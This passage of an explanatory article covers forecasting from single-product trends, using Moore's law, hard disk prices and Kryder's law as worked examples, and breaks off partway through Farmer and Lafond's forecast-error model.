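# Forecasting future capability from the price and performance trends of single products

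## What a single-product trend is and how it is used in forecasting

A single-product trend is the record over time of one measure of one kind of product, such as the price of a gigabyte of disk storage or the number of components on a computer chip. Forecasters fit a line or curve to this record and extend it beyond the last data point. Sometimes they only want to predict the measure itself, as when a company that stores a lot of data estimates what disks will cost in three years. More ambitious forecasters use the trend to predict capability, meaning what people or machines can do with the product. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil, for example, has used the trend in computing power per dollar to predict the arrival of machine intelligence.

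The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) lists extrapolation as one of several approaches to forecasting technology, alongside expert judgement, formal models and scenarios. Extrapolation assumes that the future will continue the past, which becomes unsafe if the forces behind the trend change. In *Quantitative Technology Forecasting*, Tsai, Berleant and colleagues (2023) divide the work into fitting a curve to the historical data and then extending it, and they say that success depends on choosing a suitable curve.

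The forecaster also has to choose a metric, which is the quantity plotted on the vertical axis together with its unit. Most technologies have several. Berleant, Kodali and colleagues (2021), in *Moore's law, Wright's law and the Countdown to Exponential Space*, looked for a metric of progress in space exploration. The launch mass of spacecraft changed little over the decades, while their working lifespan doubled about every seven years, with most of the gain coming before the 1990s. The same difficulty arises with computers, where processor clock frequency stopped climbing while other measures of the same chips kept improving. Many forecasters prefer price-performance, which is how much of a product's useful quantity one dollar buys. If the price of a gigabyte halves, price-performance in gigabytes per dollar doubles.

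### The arithmetic of exponential trends

An exponential trend is change by the same percentage each year. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, write it for the cost of a technology as

p(t) = p(0)·exp(μt)

where p(0) is the cost at the start, t is the time in years, and μ is the drift, the average yearly change in the logarithm of the metric. The drift is negative when the cost falls. Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives

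ln p(t) = ln p(0) + μt

which is the equation of a straight line with slope μ. This is why forecasters like a logarithmic axis, on which equal distances stand for equal ratios, so that the step from $1 to $10 is as long as the step from $10 to $100. On such an axis an exponential trend is straight, and a ruler is enough to extend it. The doubling time (or halving time, for a falling price) is ln 2, about 0.693, divided by the size of the drift.

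Suppose a product costs $1,000 today and its price falls 40% a year. Each year's price is 0.6 times the last, so the drift is ln 0.6, or −0.51, and the price halves every 1.36 years. After ten years the product costs about $6, or 1/165 of its original price. If the price falls 15% a year instead, the product costs $197 after ten years, or about a fifth of its original price.

| Fall per year | Drift μ | Halving time | Price after 10 years | Price after 20 years |
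|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | −0.16 | 4.27 years | 5 times lower | 26 times lower |
| 35% | −0.43 | 1.61 years | 74 times lower | about 5,500 times lower |
| 40% | −0.51 | 1.36 years | 165 times lower | about 27,000 times lower |

The rows for 35% and 40% matter most in practice because a few years of noisy prices will often fit either slope. Picking the wrong one puts the forecast off by a factor of 2.2 after ten years and 5 after twenty. In general, an error of δ in the drift puts the forecast off by a factor of exp(δt), which grows exponentially with the length of the forecast.

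Some real records show no trend. Farmer and Lafond point out that the inflation-adjusted price of coal has fluctuated by a factor of about three over 150 years, with no long-run trend. Other records contain a structural break, which is a lasting change in the slope. A single line fitted to such a record has a slope that matches neither period, and extending it can give a worse forecast than using only the recent data.

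### Moore's forecast of 1965 and his revision of 1975

Gordon Moore made the most famous extrapolation of a single-product trend in 1965, when he directed research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor. *Electronics* magazine had asked him to look ten years ahead. Integrated circuits, which put many electronic components on one piece of silicon, were then expensive, and the military was their main buyer. In *Moore's Law at 40*, Moore (2006) recalled that he mainly wanted to tell readers that these circuits would become the cheap way to build electronics.

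Putting more components on a chip spreads the cost of the silicon and the package over more of them, but past a certain point defects spoil so many chips that the cost per component rises again. Moore's *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965) plotted the number of components at which the cost per component was lowest, which it put at about 50 for that year. The first data point was a single transistor from 1959, and the last was a device with about 60 components that Fairchild was soon to introduce. IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law* counts five points in all. The points lay close to a line that doubled every year. Six doublings had taken the count from 1 to about 64, and ten more would take it to about 65,000 in 1975. Moore thought the rate was "a bit more uncertain" over the longer term but saw no reason for it to change much within ten years.

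In 1975 Intel, which Moore had since co-founded, was preparing a memory chip with some 32,000 components, half the number he had forecast. The Los Angeles Times' *Better, Cheaper Chips* describes this as nine doublings in ten years where Moore had expected ten. That is a small error for a thousandfold extrapolation from five data points, and Mollick (2006), in a history of the law, calls the forecast "quite accurate". Tuomi, in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law*, objects that Moore had changed the metric, because the 1965 forecast was about the chip with the cheapest components and the 1975 check used the most complex chip available. The chip was also atypical, a charge-coupled device that Intel sold for only a few months. Tuomi is right about the metric, so the comparison tests a forecast close to the original but not identical to it. The choice of chip matters less, since by his own account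 Intel also introduced a more ordinary memory chip that year with a similar total, made up of over 16,000 transistors and about as many capacitors.

Moore's revision is more instructive than his first forecast because it separates the sources of growth. In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) split the 65,000-fold increase in components per chip since 1959 into factors. Larger chips accounted for a factor of about 20 and finer lines for about 32, or 640 together. He attributed the remaining factor of about 100 to "circuit and device cleverness", chiefly wasting less of the chip's surface. The newest memory designs had almost no wasted space left, so he doubted that cleverness could contribute more than another factor of four. It had supplied nearly half of the growth on a logarithmic scale. Without it, the number of components would double every two years instead of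 every year, and Moore expected this slower rate by the end of the decade.

Moore predicted the new slope correctly, but the slowdown began at once, earlier than he expected. He had counted on several generations of charge-coupled memories to sustain the yearly doubling for a while, but stray radiation from the packaging erased bits in them and Intel abandoned them. The drift in the formula fell from 0.69 to about 0.35. Moore foresaw the slowdown because he knew how engineers had achieved the earlier growth, not because of anything in the plotted points.

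Moore sometimes extrapolated a trend without examining what caused it. In the same speech, he said that the silicon wafers manufacturers cut into chips had grown about as fast as the chips themselves and would probably keep growing. A colleague later told him that the trend implied wafers 57 inches across by 2000. Moore told this story in 2006 as an example of how ridiculous such extrapolations can be. The industry was then using wafers 300 millimetres (about 12 inches) across.

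### Why an early S-curve looks like an exponential

Growth in a physical quantity usually meets a limit of some kind. An S-curve, also called a sigmoid or logistic curve, describes growth that looks exponential at first, then slows and levels off. (For a price, the corresponding shape is a fall that flattens out at a floor.) The standard version has the equation

dy/dt = k·y·(1 − y/L)

where k is the early growth rate and L is the ceiling. While y is small compared with L, the bracket is close to 1 and the equation is nearly dy/dt = k·y, whose solution is an exponential.

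A logistic curve falls below its initial exponential by exactly the fraction of the ceiling it has reached, so at 5% of the ceiling it is 5% lower. On a logarithmic chart that spans a factor of 1,000, that gap takes up less than a hundredth of the height and is easily lost in the scatter of the points. Even at half the ceiling, when growth is already slowing sharply, the curve is only one doubling below the exponential's straight line, on a chart about ten doublings tall.

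Better statistics do not remove the problem. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) shows that early data contain much information about the growth rate but very little about the ceiling or the turning point. It constructs S-curves with different ceilings that coincide exactly until the lowest reaches half its ceiling, so even unlimited perfect measurements up to that point could not distinguish them.

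A cautious forecaster should not always fit an S-curve. Sandberg and colleagues found that such fits tend to place the turning point close to the present and the ceiling at about twice the current level, whatever the truth. The geologist M. King Hubbert predicted in 1956 that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000, and many later forecasts put the peak just ahead while production kept rising. Knowledge from outside the record helps, such as a physical limit or the size of a population that an epidemic cannot exceed. Researchers still disagree about which curve to use for measurements of AI. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fits an S-curve to data that others read as exponential.

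### The four-step argument

Forecasts that run from a single product to future capability tend to share one structure, though few of them spell it out.

1. *The record is exponential.* The metric has changed by roughly the same percentage each year for as long as the data go back.
2. *It will continue.* The same percentage change will hold until the date of the forecast.
3. *The product stands for technology more widely.* Other technologies, or at least the ones that matter for the forecast, are improving in a similar way.
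4. *A cheaper or better product brings new capability.* People or machines will be able to do things that the old price or performance ruled out.

Moore's 1965 article contains all four steps. He drew the trend line, extended it, said that "the future of integrated electronics is the future of electronics itself", and predicted home computers, automatic controls for cars and portable communications equipment, all of which came. But he gave a number and a year only for the components, so the later steps of his argument are much harder to score than the earlier ones.

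The argument depends on all four steps, and any one can fail while the others hold. A forecaster who considers the steps independent and each 80% likely to hold should give the whole argument a 41% chance of being sound. Even if the argument fails, the predicted capability may still arrive by another route.

Many data points, spread over many doublings of a metric whose definition stays the same, support the claim that a trend has been exponential. The claim that it will continue needs further evidence, because a trend that has held so far can still bend next year, as happened with Moore's wafers. One kind of evidence is the hindcast, a forecast that uses only the data available at some past date, so that it can be compared with what followed. Another is an account of what produces the trend and how much of that remains. This account sometimes includes the producers' own plans. Moore wrote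 in 2006 that once chip makers saw a new generation of manufacturing technology arriving every three years, they moved to two years to get ahead of their competitors. Tuomi denies that Moore's law drove the industry, and credits the unusual economic conditions in which the industry grew.

Showing that a product represents technology in general requires measuring other technologies. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) covers 1,757 of them, which together account for 97% of US patents from 1976 to mid-2015. It estimates most of the rates indirectly. For 30 technologies with known rates of improvement, the researchers related the rate to how central the technology's patents are in the network of patent citations, then used this relation to estimate the rest. They estimated that 82.7% of technologies improve by less than 25% a year, and more than 60% by less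 than 12.5%. Only 201 exceed 36.5% a year, the rate they use for integrated chips, and many of those are in software and telecommunications. The estimates are about 7% for pharmaceuticals and 9% for electric motors. Single estimates may be well off, but the overall distribution resembles the one Farmer and Lafond found in actual cost records. Over ten years, improvement of 36.5% a year multiplies performance by 22, while 12.5% multiplies it by about 3. Chips are therefore a poor sample of technology in general, although they may be a fair sample for a forecast that depends only on computing.

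Linking a product's trend to capability requires a measure of what people achieve with the product. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) collected such measures in five fields and found that exponential growth in computing power was accompanied by linear gains. Ten times the computing power improved three-day weather forecasts by a third of a degree, protein-structure predictions by 6.7 points on a 100-point scale, and chess programs by 242 points on the Elo scale used to rate players. Linear gains can still add up to a dramatic change. Chess programs improved by about 38 Elo points a year from 1957 to 2019, going from novice level to far beyond any human.

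Whether the trend is linear also depends on the unit. Elo is a logarithmic scale, on which an extra 242 points multiplies the odds of winning by about four. Chess software also improved in those decades, along with computing power. Thompson and colleagues cite a study in which a modern chess program, running on a 1994 personal computer, would have played at the level of Garry Kasparov, the world champion IBM needed the Deep Blue supercomputer to beat.

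## Storage per dollar: hard disks from 1956 to 2026

In 2003 the economist Brad DeLong worked out how far the price of hard disk storage had fallen since the mid-1980s, in a *Wired* passage that Piquepaille quotes in *Mass Storage Leaves Microchips in the Dust*. Ten megabytes had once cost $1,000, while the disk in front of DeLong held 60 gigabytes, 6,000 times as much, and cost less than $100. At the old price it would have cost $6 million, so the price of storage had fallen 60,000-fold in 18 years.

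The drift follows from these two prices:

μ = −ln(60,000)/18 = −11.0/18 = −0.61

Storage per dollar therefore doubled about every 1.1 years (0.693/0.61). The price fell 46% a year, so storage per dollar rose 84% a year. DeLong called this "more than a dozen times the force of Moore's law". The popular version of that law, a doubling every 18 months, gives a factor of 4,096 over 18 years, and the factor of 60,000 for disks is about 15 times as large. The yearly rates are much closer, with a drift of 0.61 for disks and 0.46 for chips.

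DeLong looked forward to a $100 device that would hold a terabyte (1,000 gigabytes). His trend line reaches that price after ln(1,000/60)/0.61 = 4.6 years, in the second half of 2007. The first terabyte drives went on sale that year, but at $400, according to Technology Liberation Front's *Amazing Gains in Digital Storage Technology* (2007). In October 2009, PhysOrg's *What Comes After Hard Drives?* (2009) still put a typical 500-gigabyte drive at about $100. Large buyers paid less. Backblaze, which stores backups online, paid an average of 11.4 cents a gigabyte in 2009, according to its *Hard Drive Cost Per Gigabyte* (2022). The $100 terabyte thus arrived around 2009 or 2010, two or three years later than on the trend line, which is a respectable result for a 17-fold extrapolation from two data points.

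Over a longer period the line fails, overestimating storage per dollar by a factor of about 38,000. At a drift of 0.61, storage per dollar would grow about 1.3 million-fold in another 23 years, so $100 would buy about 76,000 terabytes in 2026. *The rise in drive prices is being driven by AI* (Shanklin, 2026) reports September shop prices of $240 for 4 terabytes and $400 for 8, so $100 bought about 2 terabytes. Storage per dollar actually grew 33-fold in those 23 years, a drift of 0.15.

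Disk prices had roughly doubled in the preceding year, which explains little of the forecast's error. In late November 2025, Amazon was selling a 26-terabyte drive for $250, according to a reader's comment on Tom's Hardware's *Hard drive prices have surged by an average of 46 percent*. At that price, $100 bought about 10 terabytes, compared with about 41,000 on DeLong's line.

DeLong also thought that cheap disks would tempt people to archive everything about themselves, including pictures and videos. One reader of Piquepaille's summary estimated that poor-quality video of an 80-year life would take up 411,000 gigabytes. On DeLong's trend line, $100 would buy that much storage in 2017, but at September 2026 shop prices it would cost about $20,000. A family's home videos need far less space. The writer at Technology Liberation Front had put off buying a high-definition camcorder for lack of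 disk space, and hoped in 2007 that the new terabyte drives would solve the problem. A capability that needs only a few more doublings can arrive roughly on time even if the trend later collapses.

### Fitting a line to the price record

DeLong's slope depends entirely on the two disks he picked. A longer record comes from John C. McCallum, who collected the lowest disk prices he could find. Our World in Data's *Historical price of disk drives* (2024) carries his series from 1956 to 2023, in 2020 dollars per terabyte. The usual way to fit an exponential trend to such a series is least squares on the logarithm of price. Write tᵢ for the date of each observation and yᵢ for the natural logarithm of its price. The fitted line y = a + μt is the one that makes the sum of the squared vertical gaps, Σ(yᵢ − a − μtᵢ)², as small as possible. Its slope is

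μ = Σ(tᵢ − t̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²

where t̄ and ȳ are the averages of the dates and of the log prices. Fitted to the raw prices instead of their logarithms, the line would depend almost entirely on the first few drives, which cost vastly more per gigabyte than anything later.

Ivan Smith's *Historical Notes about the Cost of Hard Drive Storage Space* lists drives advertised from 1956 onwards, chosen for their low cost per megabyte. The Mary Sue's *The Cost of a Gigabyte Over the Years* reproduces eight rounded prices from Smith, a shorter list that is easier to work through by hand. For these eight prices, the fraction's numerator is −346.5 and its denominator is 619.9, so the drift is −0.56, a fall of 43% a year.

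| Year | Price per gigabyte | Price on the fitted line | Actual price ÷ line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1981 | $300,000 | $770,000 | 0.4 |
| 1987 | $50,000 | $27,000 | 1.9 |
| 1990 | $10,000 | $5,000 | 2.0 |
| 1994 | $1,000 | $540 | 1.9 |
| 1997 | $100 | $101 | 1.0 |
| 2000 | $10 | $19 | 0.5 |
| 2004 | $1 | $2.01 | 0.5 |
| 2010 | $0.10 | $0.07 | 1.4 |

The line accounts for 98% of the variance in the logarithm of price, but this is weak evidence for a single exponential, because almost any series that falls by a factor of three million will give a high figure, whatever its shape. The errors in the last column are more informative. If prices followed one steady trend, the errors should be scattered at random, but three prices in a row are well above the line and later two in a row are well below it, because the slope was changing. From 1990 onwards, successive tenfold falls took four, three, three,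 four and six years, and the next, from ten cents to one cent, took about 15.

Extended to 2026, the fitted line gives about 11,000 terabytes for $100, over 5,000 times the actual amount. Smith's prices typically lie within a factor of two or so of the line, but a realistic prediction interval, the range in which the future price should fall with a stated probability, would have to be far wider than that scatter suggests.

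### How the slope depends on the window and the metric

The measured growth rate depends heavily on the years chosen. Econlib, an economics site, used the dates when disk prices passed round numbers. From 1984 to 1994 the price fell from $100 to $1 a megabyte, so storage per dollar grew 58% a year. Over the next decade the price fell to $1.15 a gigabyte, and storage per dollar roughly doubled every year. AI Impacts' *Costs of information storage* found that prices fell tenfold every 4.6 years on average between 1985 and 2015, and at the same average rate over the 60 years from 1955, though the longer series mixes disks with other kinds of storage. It also noted that prices had hardly dropped between 2011 and 2015.

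| Record | Window | Drift μ | Fall per year | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith | 1981–1990 | −0.37 | 31% | 1.9 years |
| Smith | 1990–2010 | −0.60 | 45% | 1.2 years |
| Smith | 1981–2010 | −0.56 | 43% | 1.2 years |
| AI Impacts | 1985–2015 | −0.50 | 39% | 1.4 years |
| Backblaze | 2009–2022 | −0.15 | 14% | 4.6 years |

A forecaster in 1990 who fitted Smith's prices up to that year would have predicted about $8 a gigabyte for 2010, when the actual price was ten cents. A forecaster in 2010 who fitted the prices from 1990 on would have predicted that $100 would buy 28,000 terabytes in 2026, which was far too optimistic. Both would have been following the sensible advice to use recent data. A longer window would not have helped much in 2010, since prices had fallen at nearly the same rate since 1981 as since 1990.

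The kind of price used matters less over long periods than over short ones. McCallum recorded the cheapest drives he found, while Backblaze reports the average of what it paid. If the cheapest drive always costs the same fraction of the average one, the two series fall at the same rate from different levels. But a series that switches from one kind of price to the other can show a spurious change. In 2009 PhysOrg's typical drive cost 20 cents a gigabyte and Backblaze's bulk purchases cost 11.4 cents, a ratio of 1.75. A series that started with the first kind of price and ended with the second would show a spurious fall in log price of ln 1.75, or 0.56. Spread over 14 years, that adds 0.04 a year to the size of the drift. Spread over three years, it adds 0.19 a year, which is more than the drift of Backblaze's own series.

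Compilers therefore have to decide which products to include, and their choices affect the result. Stanford's *Memory Prices*, which extends McCallum's disk series to 2026, leaves out floppy disks and a multi-disk system that cost four to six times as much per gigabyte as single drives sold in the same months. For months after mid-2024, it uses the cheapest new consumer drive sold by Amazon itself, excluding refurbished drives and those made for data centres. These choices are reasonable, but data centres now buy most of the industry's output, and the prices they pay could diverge from a consumer series.

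Adjusting for inflation makes the fall in price steeper, because a dollar used to buy more. HumanProgress' *Vastly Cheaper Computation* converts $18.7 million in 1984 into $46.4 million in 2018 dollars, which implies inflation of about 2.7% a year. Adjusting for that hardly matters when the drift is large, as it only moves from −0.60 to −0.63. But the slower drift of recent years would move from −0.15 to −0.18, so a forecaster using it has to say whether the forecast is in nominal or inflation-adjusted dollars.

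### Bits per square inch and dollars per gigabyte

Engineers usually follow a different metric, areal density, the number of bits per square inch of platter. Its steady rise is called Kryder's law, after Mark Kryder, chief technology officer of the disk maker Seagate when *Scientific American* published an article under that title in 2005. The Register's *Kryder's law craps out* quotes the article's figures of 2,000 bits per square inch in 1956 and 100 billion by 2005. That is a 50-million-fold increase in 49 years, or a doubling every 1.9 years. The Register describes this as much faster than Moore's law, but it is slower than a doubling every 18 months.

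The same article predicted that small hard drives would soon move into phones, cameras and household appliances and displace flash memory, which stores data on chips. As The Register points out, flash displaced small hard drives instead. The article was right about how fast disks were getting denser, but that did not make them suitable for phones.

Forecasters often treat density and price as interchangeable. If a platter costs the same to make and holds twice as many bits, each bit should cost half as much. Kryder assumed, as a first approximation, that cost per gigabyte was inversely proportional to density. David Rosenthal (2012), in *Bits per square inch vs. Dollars per GB*, reports that his co-author Daniel Rosenthal checked this assumption and found that higher density explained roughly three quarters of the fall in price per gigabyte over about two decades.

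Rosenthal suggested three sources for the remaining quarter. Manufacturers were selling more drives each year, which spread their fixed costs. They had also become better at building drives, and competition had pushed their profit margins down to a few per cent. In his view, all three trends had reversed by 2012: sales were falling, the next generation of drives was proving extremely hard to make, and the few surviving manufacturers had raised their margins. He concluded that factors other than density would do little to lower prices in the medium term, and might even raise them.

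Later data partly support him. If the three quarters refers to the logarithm of price, density contributed about 0.45 of the drift of 0.60 between 1990 and 2010, and everything else about 0.15. Rosenthal's *Library of Congress Storage Architecture Meeting 2026* (2026) reports figures from IBM's Georg Lauhoff and Sassan Shahidi in which density growth slows around 2010 to about 11% a year, a drift of 0.10. Density growth alone would then have cut prices by about 10% a year, but Backblaze's fell by 14%. Other savings had therefore shrunk a great deal but not vanished. Backblaze mentions one of them, that manufacturers fitted more platters into the same case.

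### Kryder's forecast for 2020

Kryder and Kim (2009), in *After Hard Drives*, asked whether any newer memory technology could displace hard disks by 2020. They examined 13 candidates and generously assumed that each would overcome its remaining technical problems. For comparison, they assumed that disks would keep improving at their then-current rate, usually given as 40% a year.

Accounts of the forecast differ. PhysOrg reported that a small drive with two 2.5-inch platters would hold more than 14 terabytes in 2020 and cost about $40. The Register gave the capacity as more than 40 terabytes. Growth of 40% a year for 11 years multiplies capacity by 40, which takes a 500-gigabyte drive to 20 terabytes and a one-terabyte drive to 40. Reaching 14 terabytes from 500 gigabytes requires growth of only 35% a year.

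Kryder and Kim projected that a 2.5-inch platter would hold 7 or 20 terabytes in 2020, depending on how the forecast is read, and both figures were too high. When The Register checked the forecast in 2014, a typical 2.5-inch platter held 500 gigabytes, so density would have had to grow 85% a year for the remaining six years to reach 20 terabytes. The largest drive on the market in 2020 held 18 terabytes, according to StorageNewsletter's *SSDs at 30TB and More*, but it used nine 3.5-inch platters holding 2 terabytes each. A 2.5-inch platter has about half the recording area, so it would hold about 1 terabyte at that density.

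The forecast price was wrong by a similar factor. At $40, a 14-terabyte drive costs 0.29 cents a gigabyte and a 40-terabyte drive costs 0.1 cents. In November 2022, two years after the target date, Backblaze was paying 1.44 cents a gigabyte, which is five times the first figure and 14 times the second.

Kryder and Kim were right, however, on the question they had set out to answer: disks would still be considerably cheaper per terabyte in 2020 than any competing technology. Flash cost nearly ten times as much per gigabyte as disk in 2009. Tom's Hardware's *Enterprise SSDs cost 18.6 times more than HDDs* reports that in August 2026 flash drives for data centres cost 18.6 times as much as disks of the same size. Lauhoff and Shahidi expect no viable alternative to disk, flash and tape within ten years. The ranking held even though Kryder and Kim had also misjudged flash, which they expected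 to reach its technical limits before 2020. Manufacturers began stacking flash cells vertically, and flash density has grown about 30% a year since 2010. Disks had such a large lead that their projected price could be wrong by a factor of ten without changing the ranking, especially as their rivals also had difficulties that Kryder and Kim had assumed away.

### Why the fall slowed

The main cause was physical. Disks of this period used perpendicular recording, which stands the magnetised regions upright in the platter's surface so that more fit side by side. Each region consists of many tiny magnetic grains. To pack in more bits, engineers have to make the grains smaller, but below a certain size ordinary heat can flip a grain's magnetisation and erase the data. A material that holds its magnetisation more firmly would prevent this, but the drive's write head, which has also had to shrink,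 cannot produce a strong enough field to write on it.

Heat-assisted magnetic recording avoids this problem. A laser briefly heats the spot being written, which makes the firm material easy to magnetise, and the spot keeps its data once it cools. In Seagate's 2008 roadmap, this method was to replace perpendicular recording in 2009, and another technology was to follow in 2013. Seagate did not begin shipping heat-assisted drives in quantity until early 2025, after more than 25 years of work. Anyone who extended the density trend in 2009 was in effect relying on that roadmap. As with Moore's 1975 revision, the useful evidence for a forecast came from the engineering.

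Floods in Thailand in October 2011 knocked out about 40% of the world's capacity to make disks, and prices jumped. Backblaze had to gather drives wherever it could, and in 2012 it asked the public to help it buy them. Its records show that the disruption lasted into 2013. Some of the increase in prices lasted longer because the industry had few competitors left, and Rosenthal describes a major increase in profit margins. By 2014, according to a chart by Preeti Gupta of the University of California, Santa Cruz, cited in The Register, disk storage cost about seven times what it would have if prices had kept falling at their pre-2010 pace.

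The floods alone cannot explain this gap. Prices had begun to fall more slowly in 2010, before the floods, and density growth also slowed, which the loss of factories would not explain. A flood raises prices temporarily, so if nothing else had changed, prices should later have returned to the old trend line, but they never did. The trend therefore had a structural break around 2010, and the floods made it harder to recognise at the time. Someone looking at 2012 prices could plausibly have attributed the whole gap to the floods and expected the old rate to resume.

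Backblaze's records cover 265,332 drives that the company bought from 2009 to November 2022. The decline in price per gigabyte slowed over that period. The average fell about 45% in the two years to January 2011, but only 26% in the two years to January 2017. In 2017 the company announced that prices could not go much lower. The average then fell from 3.3 cents a gigabyte to 1.44 cents by November 2022, and Backblaze admitted that it had been wrong.

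Backblaze summarises its price record as a fall of 0.52% a month, which is misleading as a basis for forecasts because it is the total fall of 87.4% divided by the number of months. A fall of 0.52% a month, compounded over nearly 14 years, would reduce prices by only about 58%. The compound rate that matches the actual prices is about 1.25% a month.

In 2022 Backblaze also predicted that the ordinary shop price would reach one cent a gigabyte in mid-2025, with drives of 22 or 24 terabytes. This required prices to fall about 13% a year, close to the average since 2009. The $250 drive of November 2025 cost just under one cent a gigabyte, so the forecast was only a little early, although this was a sale price and Backblaze had specified a stable one. By January 2026 Tom's Hardware was reporting that a 24-terabyte drive cost $500, or 2.1 cents a gigabyte.

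### Larger drives at higher prices, 2025–2026

Disk technology was improving again when prices rose. In June 2026 Rosenthal wrote that Seagate had started to ship heat-assisted drives of 40 terabytes. The capacity of the largest drive had therefore grown by about 14% a year since 2020, and Rosenthal thinks the new method could speed up density growth significantly. AnandTech's *Seagate's Roadmap* had earlier quoted Seagate's chief technology officer as saying the company was on track for 50 terabytes by 2026.

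Prices rose because companies building data centres for AI wanted far more storage than manufacturers could supply. Early in 2026 the chief executive of Western Digital, Seagate's main rival, told investors that the company was "pretty much sold out" for the year. Futurism's *AI Data Centers Are Now Spiking Hard Drive Prices* adds that just under 90% of the company's revenue came from cloud customers. In June TechNews' *AI 加持、通用型缺貨 HDD 價格連 5 季上漲、漲幅擴大* (2026), citing the Japanese newspaper Nikkei, reported that contract prices had risen for five quarters in a row. Manufacturers served data centres first, leaving ordinary drives in short supply just as Chinese computer makers wanted more of them. By August, Seagate and Western Digital had sold their output of data-centre drives through 2027.

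Tom's Hardware gives one of the steeper increases, from $495 to $1,216 in a year for a 30-terabyte disk. The figures come from an index by VDURA, which sells systems combining disks with flash and has already revised some of its flash prices. But the shop prices that Shanklin found had also doubled, and memory chips had become much more expensive. *Hard Drive Prices Have More Than Doubled* (Loynds, 2026) describes a further cause from outside the storage industry, the supply of helium. The largest drives contain helium so that their platters spin with less turbulence. Qatar supplies about a third of the world's helium, and in March 2026 Iranian missiles struck the industrial city where Qatar produces it.

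VDURA's disk cost 4.1 cents a gigabyte in August 2026, more than Backblaze's average drive had in 2017. Price depends on demand, how quickly factories can expand, and how much profit sellers can take, as well as on production cost, so the higher price doesn't show that disk technology got worse. A price trend measures technological progress well only when these other influences stay roughly constant or when the technology improves so fast that their effects are small by comparison.

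For disks, the second condition held until about 2010. At the pace of the 1990s and 2000s, 14 months of progress cancelled a doubling of the price. It takes more than four and a half years at the pace since then, so a price shock of the same size distorts a recent trend line much more. The price per gigabyte fell 14% a year from Smith's ten cents in 2010 to the cheapest drive of November 2025. If that drive's price had doubled by September 2026, as shop prices generally did, the average decline since 2010 would be about 10% a year, with no change in the technology.

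The right metric depends on the purpose of the forecast. An archivist buying disks in 2027 needs the price, including the effect of shortages. Areal density is a better measure of whether engineers can still put more data on a platter, because a surge in demand cannot lower it.

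## How far ahead trends can be trusted: a test on 53 technologies

The disk forecasts of the 2000s were single figures, and nobody could say beforehand whether they would be off by a factor of two or a thousand. To estimate the likely range of error, Farmer and Lafond collected the yearly costs of technologies as different as transistors, polystyrene and beer, made hindcasts from each past date, and recorded the errors. A forecaster can use these thousands of errors to calculate how wide a prediction interval should be, provided that the next technology behaves like those in the collection.

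### Shocks that vanish and shocks that last

Costs scatter around any trend, so a forecaster has to decide what this year's deviation means for later years. The regression behind the fitted line for disk prices has the form

y(t) = y(0) + μt + e(t)

where y(t) is the natural logarithm of the cost in year t, μ is the drift, and e(t) is a deviation unrelated to those of other years. If a flood lifts the price 50% above the line this year, the forecast for next year is still a price on the line. The shock vanishes.

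Farmer and Lafond prefer a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

Here each year's cost is the previous year's cost changed by the drift and a new shock, n(t). The shocks come from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation K, which measures how noisy the technology is. The cost has no tendency to return to an earlier trend line, so after t years it contains the sum of all t shocks, not just the latest one as in the regression.

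The choice between a regression and a random walk makes a large difference. Suppose a flood raises the last of 20 yearly prices by 50%. This increases the forecast for ten years ahead by 14% with a regression through all 20 points, and by 86% with a random walk. The random walk forecast rises so much because it starts from the higher price and because that price makes the past decline look slower.

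Neither treatment is right for every shock. For disks, the floods in Thailand were a shock that should fade, while the limits of perpendicular recording were a lasting one. Farmer and Lafond found, though, that the random walk gave more accurate forecasts than regression on average, especially over short periods.

An earlier study shows why short forecasts do poorly. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) fitted regression lines to 62 cost records from much the same database. Solar electricity had recently become more expensive, so its last observed cost was above the line, and the forecast for the next year dropped sharply to the line. They kept the regression partly because its errors were more stable. A random walk forecast starts from the last price, which is a disadvantage if that price was a fluke.

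### The forecast and the growth of its error

The forecast for τ years ahead is simple:

ŷ(t+τ) = y(t) + μ̂τ

The hats mark estimates. The forecaster takes the latest cost and lets it change at the estimated drift, which is the average of the last m yearly changes. When these changes are added up, every cost between the first and the last cancels out, leaving

μ̂ = [y(t) − y(t−m)] / m

Only the first and last data points affect the slope. Ivan Smith's disk prices, for instance, fell from $300,000 a gigabyte in 1981 to ten cents in 2010, which gives a drift of −0.51. The regression through all eight prices in the earlier table gave −0.56. The points in between still affect the estimate of K, and so the width of the interval.

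The forecast can go wrong in two ways. New shocks will arrive, and the estimated drift will differ somewhat from the true one. If the shocks are independent, the variance of the error in the logarithm of cost is

K²(τ + τ²/m)

The τ term comes from the new shocks. Each year's shock adds K² to the variance, so τ years add τK². A longer historical record doesn't reduce this part.

The τ²/m term comes from error in the estimated drift. The estimate is an average of m yearly changes, so its variance is K²/m. Forecasting τ years ahead multiplies the error by τ and its variance by τ². A longer record makes this term smaller. It equals the other term, τ, when the forecast covers as many years as the record, and is larger for longer forecasts. With five yearly changes and a 20-year forecast, τ is 20 and τ²/m is 80, so four fifths of the variance comes from uncertainty about the drift.

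A forecaster also has to estimate K, and a few yearly changes give only a rough value. Farmer and Lafond therefore use Student's t distribution, which resembles the normal distribution but has fatter tails. When errors are measured in units of the estimated K, having to estimate K doubles the expected squared error with five yearly changes (m = 5), but raises it by only about 12% with 20.

These formulas let Farmer and Lafond pool forecast errors from very different technologies. A 10% error would be large for milk and tiny for computer memory, but dividing each error by the technology's own estimated K and by the square root of (τ + τ²/m) should make all the errors follow the same distribution, whatever the technology and however far ahead the forecast. They could then test the model on dozens of cost records together, since a single record of 15 or 20 years is too short.

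### Correlated shocks

The simple version of the model gave intervals that were too narrow. Real shocks tend to come in runs, with an unusually good year for costs followed by another. Some of this may be an artefact of the data, because many records give the average cost over each year, and averaging a random walk makes neighbouring changes look alike. Farmer and Lafond allowed for these runs by letting part of each shock carry over into the next year:

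y(t) − y(t−1) = μ + v(t) + θ·v(t−1)

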